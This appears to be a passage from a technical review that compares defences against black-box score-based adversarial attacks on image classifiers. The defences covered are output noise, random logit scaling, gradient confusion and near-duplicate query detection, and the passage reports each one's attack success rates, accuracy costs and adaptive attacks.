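Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise directly to the probabilities and attacked 100 ImageNet images. Here τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each probability. The NES attack's success rate fell from 100% to 73% at τ = 0.01, 2% at τ = 0.1 and 1% at τ = 0.24. The Bandits attack's success rate fell from 92% to 58%, 7% and 6% at the same three values of τ.

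### What the noise costs honest users

Noise in the probabilities can also change the label that an honest user sees. If the top class leads another by Δ, their noisy order is wrong with probability

Φ(−Δ/(τ√2)),

because the difference of two independent errors has standard deviation τ√2. (The printed formula in *Output Randomization* divides by the variance instead, which must be a slip.) With τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 is lost about 8% of the time, while at τ = 0.01 it is practically safe.

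This covers only two classes, but ImageNet has 1,000. The largest of 999 independent errors is typically 3.2τ. At τ = 0.24 that is 0.78, so even an image with probability 0.9 for the correct class and almost 0 for each of the others would get a wrong label about 31% of the time. The middle noise level, τ = 0.1, is safe for such an image but not for one whose top probability is 0.4.

Park and colleagues also let the attacker average over repeated queries and doubled the query limit. ZOO still failed with its usual optimiser, but averaging let it succeed with its alternative optimiser, a Newton method, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against noise with τ = 1. No useful service could add that much noise, because a ten-class model that was completely certain of the right answer would return a wrong label about two times in three.

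### Random logit scaling

A defence does not reduce accuracy if it never changes the order of the classes. *Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, multiplies all logits by a positive random number m, drawn from a uniform distribution for each new query. This changes the ratio of two probabilities from p_i/p_j to (p_i/p_j)^m. The top class stays the same, and the log-probability margin M becomes mM.

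For m between 0.5 and 10, the mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the error in the margin is about half the size of the margin. This error is usually much larger than the effect of a small perturbation. Unlike added noise, it shrinks as the image approaches the decision boundary and never makes a correctly classified image look misclassified.

The tests allowed 10,000 queries and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per data set. The input noise column is for an older defence that adds Gaussian noise of width 0.02 to the image and lowered this network's accuracy by 3.4 points.

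| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, undefended | Input noise | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-50, ImageNet, undefended | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 48.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 79.0% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 100% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 60.3% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 100% | 21.4% |
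| Bandits | 100% | 54.9% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 27.5% |

NES and ZO-signSGD, which average over a batch, keep most of their success on CIFAR-10. SignHunter easily beat NES on networks without this defence, but here it loses more than four-fifths of its successes, as expected from the argument about single comparisons. Bandits also has little protection against an outlying answer, because it updates its gradient estimate after every pair of queries.

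The defence makes the confidence scores less reliable. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, rose from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrow range and to 0.045 with the wide one. The ResNet-18 has an error rate of 0.0447, so its calibration error would also be 0.0447 if it assigned full confidence to every answer. With the wide range, the scores therefore add little to the label, and the service could get much the same protection by withholding them.

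In the adaptive test, Square Attack used the average of k answers for each image. Its success rate against the narrow range rose from 40% at k = 1 to 55% at k = 10 and 74% at k = 100. Against the wide range, it rose from 36% to 43% and 73%. At k = 100, the defence therefore stopped only about a quarter of attacks, though other randomised defences did worse, with attack success rates of about 84%. Using one random number per answer also hides only the overall scale of the logits and leaves their relative sizes exact. The published tests don't examine this leak.

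*Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that its defence does little against label-only attacks, but adds that these need far more queries. That no longer holds for untargeted attacks. The label-only method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues needed a median of 36 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same radius, and the defence would not change any of the labels that method uses.

### Scores that point the wrong way

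Averaging removes variance but not bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, therefore returns scores with a deliberate, repeatable error. (It has one author in common with *Random Logit Scaling*.) For each query, the defence takes these steps:

1. Compute how every logit changes with every pixel, and from this the true gradient of the margin between the top two classes.
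2. Search for an altered probability vector whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while the absolute changes in the probabilities add up to at most 0.5.
3. Rescale the vector so that it sums to 1, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

On ImageNet the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The defence makes each answer take about 15% longer.

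Within 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate under the ℓ∞ limit from 99.4% to 30.7%, while random logit scaling cut it to 47.3%. The defence cut SignHunter's success rate from 99.0% to 14.5%, and random logit scaling cut it to 21.1%. On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, an older deterministic defence called AAA did better against both attacks. The paper did not test NES or NATTACK.

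The misdirection is weaker than the name suggests. During Square Attack runs on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the exposed and the true gradient averaged 25° to 28°. For a linear loss, a step 27° away from the best direction still makes 89% of the progress of an equally long step in that direction. The paper's theorem for random search implies that when the gradients of two linear losses differ by 27°, only 15% of random changes improve one loss and worsen the other. That should slow Square Attack, but it hardly explains a fall from 99% to 31%. Perhaps the optimiser's solution jumps between neighbouring images and so adds errors that the angles don't capture.

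There is also a limit to how far such a defence can mislead a wide search. If the returned loss never differs from the true one by more than e, then the slope of J in any direction changes by at most

e · E|u₁| / σ ≈ 0.8e/σ.

With σ = 0.1 and e = 0.05, that is 0.4, which is small compared with the running example's gradient of length 3.2. With e = 0.5 it is 4, enough to reverse the gradient. A defender who wants to mislead wide searches therefore has to distort the scores heavily. This defence does so on ImageNet, where the changes added up to 0.58 on average and as much as 1.25, above the intended limit of 0.5, presumably because the rescaling comes after the search.

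Two adaptive versions of Square Attack were tested against gradient confusion on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten answers gave a success rate of 24.0%, and the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever progress stalls, reached 30.1%. *Random Logit Scaling* had introduced Pendulum to break AAA, where it raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%. The ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion on the same model, so both adaptations made the attack weaker if they used the same limit, which the paper doesn't state. Averaging wasn't likely to help, because the ten answers are identical. The tests show that two attacks designed for other defences don't break this one, which is much weaker evidence than surviving an attack designed for it.

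### Near-duplicate queries

All these defences treat each query in isolation. A service can also compare queries with one another, and a search around one mean is conspicuous because its queries are unusually close together. Two samples from the same Gaussian are about σ√(2d) apart, which is a Euclidean distance of 0.73 for the NES attack on Inception-v3. If two unrelated photographs differ by 0.3 in a typical coordinate, they are about 155 apart, some 200 times as far.

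The mean moves from round to round, but the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 keeps every image in the attack within an ℓ2 distance of about 26 from the original. The median attack thus sends 11,550 variations of one photograph. NATTACK's images on CIFAR-10 are at most 3.4 apart, compared with roughly 17 for unrelated pictures. A detector that keeps a compact fingerprint of each recent query and counts close matches could notice either attack within its first batch.

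Noisy answers and detection support each other. *Random Logit Scaling* points out that an attacker has to send many more queries to average out its randomness, which makes the attack easier to detect. In the noise table above, an attacker who sends 11 times as many queries also sends 11 times as many near-duplicates.

To detect near-duplicate queries, the service has to store information about its users' images. It also has to tolerate near-duplicates from legitimate users, such as successive video frames, burst photographs and automatic retries. A low detection threshold therefore causes false alarms, while a high one lets short attacks finish. Researchers have since questioned how well this detection works against attackers who adapt to it.
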